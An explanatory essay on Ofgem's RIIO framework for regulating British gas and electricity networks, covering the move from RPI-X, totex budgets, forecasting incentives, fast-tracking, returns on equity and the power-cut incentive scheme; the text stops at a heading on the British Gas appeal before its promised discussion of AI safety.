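# RIIO: how Ofgem pays energy networks for outputs and innovation, and whether the method could serve frontier AI safety

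## Why Ofgem replaced RPI-X with RIIO

RIIO is the framework that Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, has used since 2013 to decide how much gas and electricity network companies may collect from customers and what they must deliver in return. The name stands for Revenue = Incentives + Innovation + Outputs. RIIO replaced RPI-X, which had applied to these companies since privatisation. Both methods are price controls, in which a regulator sets in advance, for several years, what a monopoly may charge and what service it must provide.

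### The networks and who pays for them

The networks are the pipes and wires that carry energy from where it is produced to the buildings that use it. Transmission companies run the high-voltage lines and high-pressure pipelines that cross the country, and distribution companies run the local wires and gas mains. Gas and electricity each have both kinds of network, which makes four sectors. Private companies own the networks, and each holds a licence for its territory.

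A household can choose its supplier, the firm that buys energy and sends the bill, but not its network, because every supplier's electricity arrives through the same cables. A rival network would have to dig up the street and lay a second set, and two sets would cost more than one. Economists call this a natural monopoly. Energy Voice, a trade news outlet, says this is why competition spread among suppliers but never among networks.

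Customers pay for the networks through their energy bills. *Electricity networks* (2020), by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, put the cost at around 20% of a typical household's electricity bill, or £130 a year on average. The Office put the electricity network companies' total regulated revenues at £8 billion. Energy Voice puts the combined cost of gas and electricity networks at just over £250 a year per household.

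Without a price control, a monopolist could raise its charges or let the service decay, and its customers would have nowhere else to go. Ofgem's difficulty in preventing this is that the companies know far more than it does about what the work costs. Jenkins (2011), in *RIIO Economics*, describes the relationship as a game that regulator and company play over and over, with unequal information and an uncertain future. Ofgem cannot check every decision, so it sets limits and rewards and leaves the company to work out the rest. (Cloda Jenkins ran the review that produced RIIO, and she warns her readers that her assessment is not independent.)

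### How RPI-X worked

From 1945 until the 1980s the state owned most British utilities. *From RPI-X to RIIO* (2010), conference slides by Frontier Economics, a consultancy that had advised Ofgem, lists complaints about state ownership: inefficiency, little commercial testing of investment plans, civil servants managing the detail, and ministers using the utilities as tools of economic policy. Privatisation transferred ownership and management to the private sector, with an independent regulator to control prices. The economist Stephen Littlechild devised the rule for controlling them, which the government first applied to British Telecom in 1984.

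The regulator estimated what the company would need over the next five years, including the cost of its capital, and set prices to match. Each year the company could raise its charges by retail price inflation (RPI) minus a percentage, X. With inflation at 3% and X at 2%, for example, charges could go up by 1%, a cut of about 2% in real terms. If the company reduced its costs faster than the regulator had expected, it kept the difference until the next review. Its profit was not capped, and it only had to keep the system safe and reliable.

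According to Frontier Economics, this pure version lasted for a single price review. Over the next sixteen years, the regulators added statistical comparisons between companies, sliding scales to encourage honest forecasts, and financial incentives tied to quality targets. They also began to set each company's revenue by adding up estimates of its separate costs. Jenkins writes that by the end, observed changes in network prices bore no relation to the formula.

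### What the RPI-X@20 review found

In March 2008 Ofgem announced RPI-X@20, a full review of the method. The work began in earnest that autumn and went through three rounds of consultation before the final decision on 4 October 2010.

Ofgem replaced RPI-X mainly because of climate policy. Britain aimed to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80% by 2050 and to make electricity generation carbon-free by 2030, so the networks would have to connect wind farms and small local generators, which they had not been designed for. Ofgem announced the decision in *Regulating energy networks for the future* (2010), which estimated that the companies would need to invest £32 billion by 2020. That was nearly double the rate of the previous twenty years and equal to three quarters of the value of their existing networks. Investment was already rising, and the Cambridge energy policy group EPRG (2011) showed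 that annual investment needs had increased from one period to another by 48% in electricity distribution and 79% in electricity transmission, with smaller rises in gas.

It was also unclear what the money should buy. The scenarios Ofgem had commissioned for the electricity grid of 2050 ranged from a larger version of the existing system to small local grids through which customers manage much of their own supply. Demand for gas pipes might hold steady, or it might dwindle as homes moved to electric heating.

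In its July 2010 consultation, Ofgem credited RPI-X with lower network charges, better service, cheaper financing and more than £35 billion of investment since privatisation. The criticisms Ofgem collected over the two years came largely from stakeholders, including the network companies. They are testimony from people who knew the industry well, and Jenkins concedes that individual companies may have been exceptions, but most of the criticisms follow from how the incentives worked.

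The clearest example is short-termism. Jenkins imagines a technology that costs a lot for four years and then gives better service at lower running cost for forty. Customers would pay less over its whole life, but a company that looks only as far as the next five-yearly review sees mostly the cost and may not adopt it. Timing also distorted decisions because, under the original rules, a saving made in the first year of a control earned the company five years of benefit, while the same saving in the last year earned it hardly any. Each review also gave the regulator a fresh look at actual costs, so a company that revealed how cheaply it could operate risked a tighter settlement next time.

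The rules also treated capital spending and running costs differently. Capital spending went into the regulatory asset value (RAV), the regulator's ongoing valuation of a company's investment, on which the company earns a return for decades. Companies recovered running costs year by year with no such return, and the reward for saving a pound differed between the two. Stakeholders thought this encouraged companies to build things. A company with an overloaded substation might install a bigger one instead of paying some customers to use less power at peak times.

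Under RPI-X, companies focused more on Ofgem than on their customers, because Ofgem decided how much they could earn. According to Jenkins, until shortly before the review neither Ofgem nor the companies had collected consistent information on what customers wanted. Cost-cutting had also drawn attention away from service. Ofgem had responded by adding incentives for quality, but these made the system harder to follow and sometimes conflicted with the incentive to cut costs.

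The most obvious harm was to research. The companies spent less on it after privatisation because they had to pay for a project immediately, while the benefit might arrive after the next review, when the regulator would pass it on to customers. In its July consultation, Ofgem concluded that RPI-X had encouraged innovation that cut operating costs within the current period, but little other innovation. Ofgem had already tried to address this with two funds, the Innovation Funding Incentive and, from 2010, the Low Carbon Networks Fund. In the accompanying impact assessment, Ofgem noted that the first fund raised research spending but left too little money for trying new technology on a working network.

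The review also considered more radical replacements. One was to set no firm limit in advance and step in only when a company abused its position. Australia had regulated airports this way with some success, but an airport's customers are airlines, which can bargain with it, whereas households cannot bargain with a gas network. Another was the North American practice of letting companies and customers negotiate a settlement. Ofgem objected that nobody in the negotiation would represent future customers. It therefore kept a limit set in advance and changed the rules that accompanied it.

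### The decision of October 2010

The biggest change concerned outputs, the results a company must deliver to customers. RPI-X had never had a full and consistent set of outputs in any of the four sectors. Under RIIO, Ofgem would write them into each company's licence in six categories: safety, reliability, customer satisfaction, the terms on which new users can connect, environmental impact and social obligations. Ofgem would reward or penalise companies according to their performance and, as a last resort, could revoke the licence of a company that persistently failed.

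Ofgem argued that without specified outputs, a regulator cannot tell a company that has become more efficient from one that has simply done less. This depends on choosing good outputs, and Ofgem set tests for them: an output should be material, controllable by the company, measurable, comparable between companies, usable in setting revenue, and lawful. If an output failed some of these tests, Ofgem would consider weakening the financial incentive attached to it. It also planned to monitor "secondary deliverables" such as the condition of equipment, because a company can keep power cuts low for some years while letting its network age. Frontier Economics, which had worked on this part of the design, warned that each time a regulator falls back on judging a company's actions instead of its results, it moves back towards supervising inputs and makes the division between its job and the managers'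 less clear.

The second change extended the price control from five years to eight, to encourage companies to plan further ahead and to reduce the number of reviews. Several companies objected because they expected more risk and only a marginal effect on long-term thinking. They also feared that the planned mid-period check on outputs would grow into a full review, leaving them in practice with a four-year control. Ofgem replied that the check would change other terms only if the outputs themselves changed, and it adopted the eight-year term.

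Ofgem merged capital and operating spending into a single budget, called totex (total expenditure), to remove the bias towards construction. Customers pay off a fixed share of totex over many years through the RAV, and pay the rest in the year the company expects to spend it. The split is the same whatever the company buys, so a new cable is treated the same way as a contract with customers to cut their peak demand. The company also keeps a fixed proportion of any saving, called the sharing factor, and bears the same proportion of any overspend, whether the spending is capital or operating.

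Finally, Ofgem promised an innovation fund, separate from the main settlement and open to outsiders as well as network companies. It described the fund as temporary because it expected RIIO's ordinary incentives to make it unnecessary in time.

Lenders finance part of the RAV and shareholders finance the rest. The baseline return is what shareholders earn if the company exactly meets its spending allowances and targets. The return on regulatory equity (RoRE) is their yearly return under the price control, including rewards, penalties and their share of any saving or overspend, as a percentage of the part of the RAV they finance. Ofgem meant to use RoRE to check each settlement as a whole. Companies that delivered for consumers should see attractive returns, and the shareholders of very poor performers might earn less than the company's lenders.

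Hannah Nixon, the Ofgem partner responsible for the review, wrote in Oxera's *Regulating Britain's energy networks* (2010) that RIIO could save customers up to £1 billion in its first eight years. The impact assessment behind that figure gives "around £1 billion" as the cautious end of a range, not the maximum. The estimate assumes that companies would find efficiency savings 1% a year higher than under RPI-X and that their capital would cost 0.25 percentage points less. Ofgem called its figures "ball-park" and the assessment largely qualitative, so the £1 billion is better read as an illustration of what modest improvements would be worth across four large industries than as a forecast.

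### Evolution or break

Opinions differed at the time on how much had changed. Four days after the decision, Frontier Economics argued at a conference in Berlin that RIIO was not a fundamental departure from RPI-X. Ofgem had rejected or weakened the most radical options, or left them for later reviews. Frontier saw the result as a return to Littlechild's original idea of strong incentives to cut costs while meeting certain requirements, except that the regulator now made the requirements explicit.

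Ofgem's own language moved in the same direction over the year. In the spring, it wrote of "fundamental changes to network regulation" in its slides for an academic workshop, *RPI-X@20* (2010). By July it was describing evolutionary changes that could have a "revolutionary impact" on how companies behave, and in November Nixon called RIIO in many ways an evolution of the earlier approach.

Frontier seems right about the machinery. RIIO kept the limit set in advance, the link to retail prices, the return on the RAV and the company's share of its own savings from the later RPI-X settlements. Jenkins considered even the disappearance of X more a change of notation than of substance. RIIO also kept the old information problem, since Ofgem would still set allowances mainly from data that the companies supplied. Jenkins thought it might still be unclear whether the main device for keeping their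 forecasts honest worked. The claim of a revolutionary impact was a prediction about how managers would respond, and nobody could test it in 2010.

The first round, RIIO-1, ran from April 2013 to March 2021 for electricity transmission, gas transmission and gas distribution. Electricity distribution followed from April 2015 to March 2023. Electricity distribution companies had only just started a five-year settlement under RPI-X when Ofgem decided to adopt RIIO. That settlement already contained early versions of several RIIO ideas, including the Low Carbon Networks Fund and the RoRE check.

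## How a RIIO-1 settlement turned outputs into revenue

Ofgem expected each round of eight-year settlements to take two to two and a half years to prepare. The procedure comes from Ofgem's *Handbook for implementing the RIIO model* (2010), which predates the settlements. Ofgem left most of the numbers to be set in each sector's review.

### The business plan

Ofgem opened a review by publishing a strategy for the sector. The strategy listed the outputs Ofgem wanted, the range in which it expected to set the cost of capital, and the conditions for an early settlement. Each company replied with a business plan that explained how it would deliver the outputs, what this would cost, and why its approach would be good value over the long term.

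Ofgem intended to read all the plans quickly and sort the companies into three groups. It would judge each company on the quality of its plan, its record in the previous period, and how its costs compared with those of similar companies. The best group would face light scrutiny, and the middle group would face about as much as under RPI-X. For the weakest group, Ofgem might send engineers to examine the investment proposals one by one.

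Ofgem could also inspect parts of a plan at random, and companies would not know in advance which methods it would use. A company that knew Ofgem would compare only operating costs could write a plan that did well on that comparison but was padded elsewhere.

Most companies then revised and resubmitted their plans. Ofgem examined the new versions, published proposals for consultation and made a final offer. A company that rejected the offer could have the dispute referred to the Competition Commission, then the competition authority.

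### Fast-tracking

Ofgem could "fast-track" a company in the best group by settling early, on terms close to the company's own plan. This saved the company's managers about a year of negotiation, and Ofgem added financial rewards. In RIIO-1 it fast-tracked the Scottish electricity transmission companies and Western Power Distribution (WPD), which owned four of the distribution network operators (DNOs) that run the local electricity networks.

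*Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018), which Ofgem commissioned from the consultancy Cambridge Economic Policy Associates (CEPA), compares WPD's terms with those of the other DNOs. WPD had a baseline return on equity of 6.4%, compared with 6.0% for the others, and kept 70% of any saving, compared with 53% to 58%. It also received an upfront reward worth 2.5% of its totex, while no other DNO received more than 0.66%. Ofgem accepted about £680m of costs in WPD's plan that it would probably have removed in a full review. CEPA estimated that, in total, WPD could collect £510m more over the eight years than it could have without fast-tracking.

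In return, customers could hope for lower forecasts from all the DNOs, since each had a reason to compete for the early settlement. CEPA found that the DNOs' first plans were about £2.2 billion closer to Ofgem's view of efficient costs than at the previous review. The companies that missed out on early settlement then cut about £560m more from their second plans than companies had at the previous review. Using WPD's figures in Ofgem's cost models saved perhaps another £40m.

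CEPA could not tell how much of this £2.8 billion was due to fast-tracking, so it calculated the share that would have to be for customers to break even. That share was 24% counting all the spending that customers would eventually pay for, and 45% counting only their charges during the eight years. CEPA thought 24% was reasonable and 45% was towards the upper end of what was believable. There are other explanations for the lower forecasts. New owners had taken over some of the least efficient DNOs, and a change in Ofgem's cost models probably made the plans look closer to its estimates. A net benefit is therefore plausible, but that conclusion depends on CEPA's judgement about how much fast-tracking lowered the forecasts.

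The case is weaker for transmission. Ofgem fast-tracked the Scottish companies despite material concerns about their first plans, and CEPA could not establish that customers gained. There were also too few similar companies to compete meaningfully. National Grid's electricity transmission business is much larger than the Scottish ones, and its gas transmission business has no direct competitor for an early settlement.

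### The totex allowance

For companies outside the fast track, Ofgem made its own estimate of efficient totex. In electricity distribution, it combined two models of total cost, weighted 25% each, with a third that added up estimates for more than 40 activities, weighted 50%. The final allowance was a weighted average of Ofgem's estimate (75%) and the company's forecast (25%).

Companies have a reason to exaggerate their forecasts, because a higher forecast produces a higher allowance. Ofgem tried to counter this with the information quality incentive (IQI), which links a company's forecast to its sharing factor, the share of any saving or overspend that it keeps or bears. A company with a low forecast receives a high sharing factor and an upfront payment, while one with a high forecast receives a larger allowance but keeps less of any saving and pays an upfront charge.

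The table shows an illustrative menu in which Ofgem's estimate is 100 and the allowance uses the 75:25 weighting. The company's gain is the upfront payment plus its sharing factor multiplied by the difference between its allowance and its actual spending.

| | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allowance | 97.5 | 100 | 102.5 |
| Sharing factor | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Upfront payment | +1.125 | 0 | −1.375 |
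| Gain if the company spends 90 | **5.25** | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| Gain if the company spends 100 | −0.25 | **0** | −0.25 |
| Gain if the company spends 110 | −5.75 | −5.00 | **−4.75** |

In every row, the company does best if its forecast matches what it later spends. Suppose it expects to spend 100 but forecasts 110. Its allowance rises to 102.5, and it keeps 45% of the extra 2.5, which is 1.125. It also pays the charge of 1.375, which leaves it 0.25 worse off than if it had forecast 100. A company that expects to spend little wants a high sharing factor, and one that expects to overspend wants a low one, so the company's choice reveals what it expects.

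The penalty for exaggerating is small here, since a forecast that is 10% too high costs the company 0.25% of totex. Ofgem could increase the penalty by spreading the sharing factors further apart, but it also wanted to control the strength of each company's incentive to save. It recognised that a narrow range of sharing factors would weaken the reward for honest forecasting.

A bigger problem is that the menu only works if Ofgem's estimate is independent of the company's forecast. Suppose the forecast of 110 leads Ofgem to raise its own estimate from 100 to 102. The same menu then gives the company an allowance of 104, a sharing factor of about 46% and a charge of about 1.1. If the company spends 100, it now gains about 0.8 by exaggerating, where before it lost 0.25, so a 2% rise in Ofgem's estimate is enough to reverse the incentive.

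Ofgem knew about this and still intended to let well-supported forecasts influence its estimate, because better information was the main reason for having the IQI. It therefore expected the IQI to improve forecasts somewhat, but not to guarantee honest ones. CEPA added that companies may dislike losses more than they value equal gains, in which case they would not choose from the menu as the theory predicts.

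### From totex to customers' bills

Once Ofgem had set the allowance, it had to decide what percentage of totex would go into the regulatory asset value (RAV) and what percentage customers would pay straight away. It chose the split at the review, partly by looking at how much long-lived investment the company planned, and then kept it the same for the whole period. Leaving out later adjustments, a company's revenue in one year is roughly:

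*revenue = the share of totex due this year + depreciation of the RAV + return on the RAV + tax*

Depreciation here is the part of the RAV that customers pay off that year. The return pays the lenders and shareholders who have financed the part still outstanding. Ofgem calculated the return as a weighted average of the cost of debt and the cost of equity. For instance, if lenders finance 60% of the RAV at 2% and shareholders finance 40% at 6%, the return is 3.6%.

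Suppose a company spends £100m and 80% of it goes into the RAV. Customers pay £20m straight away and pay off the other £80m in equal parts over 45 years. Depreciation on the £80m is about £1.8m a year and the return in the first year is about £2.9m, so customers pay about £4.7m for it in the first year and less each year as the balance shrinks. The percentages are illustrative, but Ofgem already used 45 years for new gas investment. For electricity it had used 20 years, even for equipment likely to last more than 40, and under RIIO it planned to move closer to the equipment's useful life.

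Ofgem fixed the cost of equity for the whole price control. It updated the cost of debt every year, using a long-term average of market interest rates, so that neither companies nor customers had to bet on interest rates eight years ahead. Ofgem based the proportion of debt in the calculation on its assumption about a typical company. A company could borrow more or less than that, and its shareholders bore any resulting gains or losses.

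### What happens to a saving

Companies rarely spend exactly their allowance. With the sharing factor applied, the amount of totex that a company can recover from customers is:

*actual spending + sharing factor × (allowance − actual spending)*

If a company has an allowance of £1,000m, spends £900m and has a sharing factor of 50%, it recovers £950m, which is £50m more than it spent. Ofgem applies the same fixed split as before to the £950m. If 80% goes into the RAV, so does £40m of the £50m gain, which means the RAV includes money the company never spent.

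This changed how long a gain lasted. Before RIIO, as CEPA explains, a company kept the benefit of a saving for five years, and the RAV followed its actual spending. Under RIIO-1, customers pay for the company's share over the life of the asset, which may be 45 years. The two methods are worth the same to the company if the return Ofgem allows on the RAV equals the company's actual cost of capital. If the allowed return is higher, the company earns the difference every year until customers have paid off the balance.

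CEPA estimated the size of this effect with a simple example. It assumed an allowed return of 4%, a real cost of capital of 3%, a sharing factor of 50%, and 80% of totex going into the RAV. A company that underspends by 10% then receives 0.4% more revenue over 45 years, in present value, than under the old method. Across all the RIIO-1 price controls, 0.4% of revenue would be about £400m. That figure only gives a sense of scale, because CEPA did not estimate the actual gap between allowed returns and the cost of capital.

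Ofgem also began to apply the sharing factor after tax, whereas earlier price controls had applied it before tax. The same percentage therefore exposed shareholders to larger gains and losses than before.

Ofgem promised not to take back a company's savings, or examine its spending in detail, if the company had delivered its outputs. The main exception was clearly wasteful spending, which Ofgem would have to show was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time. Without this promise, managers would have had little reason to look for savings, since Ofgem could have claimed them later. But the promise meant that Ofgem had to set the right allowance at the start and be able to tell whether the company had delivered its outputs.

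### Why a single budget weakens the bias towards building

Suppose a company has planned a £10m substation, then finds it could instead pay customers £8m to use less electricity at peak times. Under older rules, it might have kept 30% of any saving on capital spending and borne all of any extra running costs (these percentages are illustrative). Cancelling the substation would have earned it £3m, but paying customers would have cost it £8m, so it would have lost £5m on a decision that saves £2m overall. With a single totex budget and a sharing factor of 50%, the company keeps £1m of the £2m saving.

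The RAV no longer favours the substation as strongly either, because the same proportion of both options goes in.

Companies still have some incentive to spend more in total, because a bigger RAV is profitable if the allowed return is above the real cost of capital. Ofgem relied on the sharing factor to outweigh this incentive and planned to calculate a minimum value for the factor. In the substation example, with 80% of totex going into the RAV, the expensive option adds £0.8m more to the RAV than the cheap one. If the allowed return is one percentage point too high, the company earns an extra £8,000 in the first year and less in later years, which is trivial compared with the £1m it gives up.

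So the calculation favours the cheaper option by a wide margin. Equal financial treatment removed one reason to prefer building, but the National Audit Office found that companies' purchases of alternatives stayed low.

### Outputs and sanctions

All of this determined what a company could collect for doing the work, and Ofgem then adjusted the total according to the results. The table gives one of Ofgem's 2010 examples of an output for each of RIIO's six categories. Ofgem left the final choice of outputs and sanctions to each review, so the right-hand column is inferred from its general rules.

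| Category | Example of an output | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Meeting the legal minimum required by the Health and Safety Executive | Legal enforcement, with no automatic financial incentive |
| Reliability and availability | Number and length of power cuts | Money |
| Environment | Carbon footprint of the network, including energy lost in the cables | Reputation, until the data are reliable enough for money |
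| Customer satisfaction | Survey scores | Money |
| Connections | Time taken to connect a new customer or generator | Money |
| Social obligations | Targets for helping vulnerable customers | Licence enforcement |

(CEPA counts seven categories, because it lists reliability and availability separately.)

Ofgem intended to use financial incentives where the output was clear and important, the data were trustworthy, and no other rule already gave the company a strong reason to deliver. Safety did not meet the last condition because the Health and Safety Executive could already punish companies. Ofgem also worried that an automatic financial incentive might make safety worse.

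Ofgem could design a financial incentive to pay for each improvement above a target and charge the same amount for each shortfall, or only to penalize shortfalls. It could also cap the total reward or penalty. Where possible, it wanted to base the rate on what customers would be willing to pay for better service. Jenkins states the general principle that a reward should be large enough to affect what a company does, but should not cost customers more than the improvement is worth to them. The power-cut incentive came closest to this design.

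Where the data were too poor for a financial incentive, Ofgem planned to publish each company's results so that customers, investors and ministers could compare them. It expected publication to influence companies less than money would. To strengthen the effect, it could consider the results when deciding how closely to examine a company's next business plan. It could also treat publication as a trial period and add a financial incentive once it trusted the measure.

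Licence enforcement was a last resort for every category. Ofgem would first warn a company that persistently failed, then order it to comply, and could revoke its licence if it disobeyed the order. But customers would still need electricity after a revocation, and Ofgem had no standard plan for who would take over the network. It expected to revoke a licence only in exceptional circumstances, so in practice the main sanctions were financial and reputational.

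### Changes during the eight years

Nobody can forecast eight years of costs accurately, so the settlement included rules for changing revenue during that period. The simplest was indexation, which adjusts revenue automatically when a published index changes. Ofgem used it for general inflation and the cost of debt. Ofgem could also allow a fixed amount for each unit of work, such as a new connection, so that a company was paid for the number it completed.

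Some changes needed a decision by Ofgem. A re-opener allowed it to reconsider part of an allowance if an event specified in advance occurred. For example, an auction might show that gas suppliers needed an unexpected new entry point to the transmission network. Ofgem would then estimate the cost and increase the company's revenue before work began. Ofgem could also review outputs halfway through the period.

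These rules protect companies from events outside their control, so lenders and shareholders may accept a lower return. But a company has less reason to keep its costs down if it can pass them on. Ofgem thought this risk was greatest when it set the extra revenue after the company had spent the money. An automatic rule can also reward the wrong thing. An earlier price control let DNOs earn more when they distributed more electricity, which may have discouraged them from helping customers use less. Ofgem later removed the rule.

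Ofgem therefore wanted few such rules, and it left some risks with the companies. The most important was the price of labour and materials. RIIO-1 gave companies a fixed allowance for the expected difference between growth in these prices and general inflation, based largely on past trends. If prices rose more slowly than the allowance assumed, companies kept part of the surplus without having done anything to earn it. These gains later became part of the dispute over companies' returns.

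Companies report their spending at the end of each year and set their charges a year ahead, so a saving takes two years to affect bills. According to Ofgem's *Regulatory financial performance annex to RIIO-1 Annual Reports* (2019), the revenue adjustment made in November 2018 reduced the companies' revenues for 2019–20 by £827m compared with the original settlements. The industry collected nearly £13 billion a year.

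### A worked example of the return

The return on regulatory equity (RoRE) combines these parts. In an illustrative case, a company has an allowance of £1,000m over eight years and spends £900m. Its sharing factor is 50%, its baseline return is 6.0%, and shareholders finance £1,000m of its RAV. It also earns £160m in rewards for its outputs.

| | Total over eight years | Per year | Return on £1,000m of equity |
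|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline return | £480m | £60m | 6.0% |
| Share of the saving | £50m | £6.25m | 0.6% |
| Output rewards | £160m | £20m | 2.0% |
| Total | £690m | £86.25m | 8.6% |

The opposite result is also possible. If the company overspent by £100m and paid £160m in penalties, its return would fall to about 3.4%.

Debt makes these percentages larger. If lenders finance 60% of the RAV, £1,000m of equity supports a RAV of £2,500m. The £20m of output rewards each year is then 0.8% of the RAV but 2.0% of the shareholders' equity.

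The example leaves out tax and assumes that the company's debt costs exactly what Ofgem allowed. It also keeps equity at £1,000m throughout, although equity changes with the RAV and Ofgem uses an average over the period. The calculation spreads the £50m evenly over the eight years, but the company would collect most of it through the RAV over several decades.

Ofgem cautions against using RoRE alone to measure efficiency, because factors outside a company's control also affect it. In the example, the return would be 8.6% whether the £100m underspend came from better management or from an allowance that was £100m too high.

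## The power-cut incentive: a well-measured output with outdated targets

Power cuts suited RIIO better than any other output. They matter to customers, companies can reduce them, and they are fairly easy to count. Ofgem had rewarded and penalised the DNOs for their record on power cuts since 2002, under the Interruptions Incentive Scheme, and it kept the scheme for their first RIIO control (2015–2023). Reliability improved, but Ofgem had set the targets so far in advance that companies were already beating them when the control began.

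### Counting power cuts

The scheme has two measures. "Customer interruptions" is the number of times in a year that customers lose supply for three minutes or longer, per 100 customers. "Customer minutes lost" is the total time customers spend without supply in those power cuts, divided by the number of customers. Suppose a network has 1,000 customers, and in a year one fault cuts off 200 of them for an hour and another cuts off 100 for half an hour. The network has 30 interruptions per 100 customers and 15 minutes lost per customer.

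Ofgem's *RIIO-ED1 regulatory instructions and guidance* (2015) requires companies to time each power cut from when they first learn of the fault, whether from a customer's call, an alarm or an employee. Some companies wait for a second call before they act, but the first call still starts the clock. Very short restorations do not stop the clock. If a customer loses supply for 2 minutes, gets it back for 2 minutes and then loses it for another 30, the company must record 34 minutes.

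The company can close the incident once every customer has had supply for three hours, or for 18 hours if it used a temporary source, so it cannot do so by connecting a generator that runs out of fuel an hour later.

Most DNOs log these details in a national fault database run by the Energy Networks Association, the industry's trade body. The guidance also covers how accurate the data must be and how to audit them. The companies count for themselves, but calls and alarms leave records that an auditor can check.

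Some power cuts count for less or not at all under the rules in Ofgem's *Strategy decision for the RIIO-ED1 electricity distribution price control* (2013). Planned interruptions count for half, because customers with notice suffer less. Ofgem adjusts the figures for severe weather if it causes at least eight times the usual daily number of higher-voltage faults within 24 hours. It also adjusts them for rare events outside a company's control, such as vandalism, if they interrupt 25,000 customers or lead to two million customer minutes of lost supply. For these rare events, it removes only the part above the threshold.

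If a company installs switches that restore supply automatically within two minutes, a fault that used to count in both measures now counts in neither, because it falls below the three-minute threshold. Customers are better off, but they still have a power cut. Ofgem decided not to reward companies for reducing these short interruptions, because customers cared more about how long power cuts lasted and the data were poor. However, one DNO reported that a group of its customers was particularly sensitive to short interruptions.

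### Rewards and targets

Ofgem based the reward on an estimate of what an interrupted supply costs customers. Its 2013 rates for the 14 DNOs add up to about £4.4m a year for each interruption per 100 customers, and £10.7m for each minute lost per customer. The networks serve 29 million homes and businesses, so this is about £15 each time one customer's supply is interrupted and 37p for each minute that customer is without power.

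Ofgem then multiplied these rates by the company's sharing factor. It reasoned that customers pay part of the cost of improving reliability, so they should keep the same share of the benefit. With a sharing factor of 55%, the £15 becomes about £8.

The scheme could raise or lower a company's RoRE by at most 2.5 percentage points in any year. The previous control had no cap on rewards. Ofgem introduced one to protect customers from excessive returns, although it expected few companies to reach it. Some probably came close. In 2013 Ofgem put the maximum for Northern Powergrid's Yorkshire company at about £13.4m a year, and the company earned £15.1m in 2017–18. Inflation could largely explain the difference.

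For planned interruptions, Ofgem set each company's target annually, using the company's own average over three earlier years. The target for 2015–16, for example, used 2011–12 to 2013–14. Ofgem had previously relied on companies' forecasts of their planned work, which gave the companies a reason to forecast too many interruptions.

For unplanned interruptions, Ofgem fixed the targets for all eight years in advance. It started from each company's average performance up to March 2013, using four years of data for most of the network and ten for the highest voltages. It then lowered the target for customer interruptions by 0.5% a year if the company was doing better than its benchmark, and by 1.5% a year if it was doing worse, until it caught up. The benchmark combined the company's own record with the industry's.

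To set the target for minutes lost, Ofgem estimated how long an interruption should last on average, again using a mixture of the company's record and the industry's, and multiplied this by an expected number of interruptions. It then lowered the result by 3% a year for faults on the high-voltage part of the network and by 1% a year for the rest.

### How much reliability improved

The National Audit Office reported in 2020 that power cuts had become about 50% less frequent and 60% shorter since the scheme began. The 60% figure probably refers to minutes lost per customer, which also fall when there are fewer power cuts. If so, the average power cut became only about 20% shorter.

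The scheme probably deserves some of the credit, and the Office thought it had driven improvements. But Ofgem also pointed to sudden improvements after new owners took over five DNOs in the Midlands, London and the south and east of England. The incentive may have encouraged the new owners to make those changes, but the overall figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the incentive and how much from better management.

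Reliability continued to improve after 2015. Ofgem's *RIIO-ED1 Annual Report 2017-18* (2019) reports an 11% fall in the number of interruptions and a 9% fall in their duration since the control began. The average customer was without power for about 36 minutes in 2017–18. All but one of the 14 DNOs met their targets for unplanned interruptions that year, and together they earned £138m from the scheme. At the end of the control in 2023, National Grid, which by then owned Western Power Distribution (WPD), reported that its distribution business was still beating its targets for both measures.

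WPD had made most of its improvement early. Separately from the scheme's targets, it had promised in its own plan that by 2023 its customers would have 16% fewer power cuts than in 2011–12 and get their supply back 23% more quickly. The trade magazine Networks reported in *WPD cuts supply interruption time by 49%* (2016) that the company had already cut interruptions by 27% and minutes lost by 49% in the first year. Two years later, according to National Grid's *Network reliability*, the reductions were 27% and 45%. WPD had stopped improving by then, but its four DNOs still earned about £38m from the scheme in 2017–18.

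### Why companies could earn rewards without improving

Each year, the scheme compares a company's performance with its target, regardless of how the company performed the year before. A company that starts ahead of its target can therefore collect a reward every year without improving.

Suppose a company has one million customers and a target of 60 interruptions per 100 customers a year, but has already reduced the number to 50. It has 100,000 fewer interruptions a year than the target allows. At £15 each, it earns £1.5m a year, or £12m over eight years, without improving further. With a sharing factor of 55%, it keeps £6.6m.

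Ofgem's targets became a little harder each year. The table shows how this would affect the reward in the example if the company stayed at 50 throughout. The 3.2% rate is the long-term average improvement that British Gas later asked Ofgem to use for weaker companies.

| Target | Eight-year reward at £15 | After a 55% sharing factor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stays at 60 | £12.0m | £6.6m |
| Starts at 60, falls 0.5% a year | £10.8m | £5.9m |
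| Starts at 60, falls 1.5% a year | £8.3m | £4.6m |
| Starts at 60, falls 3.2% a year | £4.4m | £2.4m |
| Starts at 50 and stays there | £0 | £0 |

The starting point for the targets matters most. Ofgem's data ended two years before the price control began and ten years before it finished. The National Audit Office found that the industry was already beating its targets when the control began, and CEPA concluded that the rewards were out of proportion to the improvement.

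The DNOs expected to collect £890m over the eight years, or nearly £4 a year for each customer. The scheme was the largest source of returns above the baseline for three of the six groups that own the DNOs. But the National Audit Office noted that some of the £890m would be offset by the cost of the companies' investments in reliability, for which Ofgem had given them no separate allowance.

A rough calculation from Ofgem's figures for 2017–18 suggests that most of the reward was for reliability that customers already had at the start of the control or soon after. Time without power fell 9% to 36 minutes per customer, a gain of about 3.6 minutes. Interruptions fell 11%, which is 5.5 fewer per 100 customers if there were about 50 at the start. At the 2013 rates, the two gains are worth about £62m a year, or £37m after a sharing factor of 60%, but the companies received £138m. Inflation would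 raise the £37m slightly, and the calculation may miss improvements made during the first year of the control.

### Why Ofgem fixed the targets early

Ofgem wanted companies to know their targets when they wrote their business plans, so they could decide which investments were worth making. It also argued that basing the targets on performance in 2013–14 would have given companies a reason to put off improvements.

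In the example, reducing interruptions by one per 100 customers earns the company £150,000 a year. If it does this in the last of the four years that Ofgem uses to set the target, the four-year average falls by a quarter of an interruption. The company then loses £37,500 in each of the next eight years, or £300,000 in total. By waiting a year, it would give up £150,000 but avoid losing £300,000.

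Ofgem avoided most of this problem by announcing its decision in March 2013, the last month the data covered, so companies had little time left to influence the result.

Early notice of targets matters less for investment than Ofgem suggested. An investment that prevents 10,000 interruptions a year earns £150,000 whether the target is 60 or 50, unless the company reaches the cap. A generous target therefore gives the company more money without making the next improvement more profitable. Companies do need to know the reward rate and how long they will keep the reward before Ofgem changes the target.

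### The British Gas appeal

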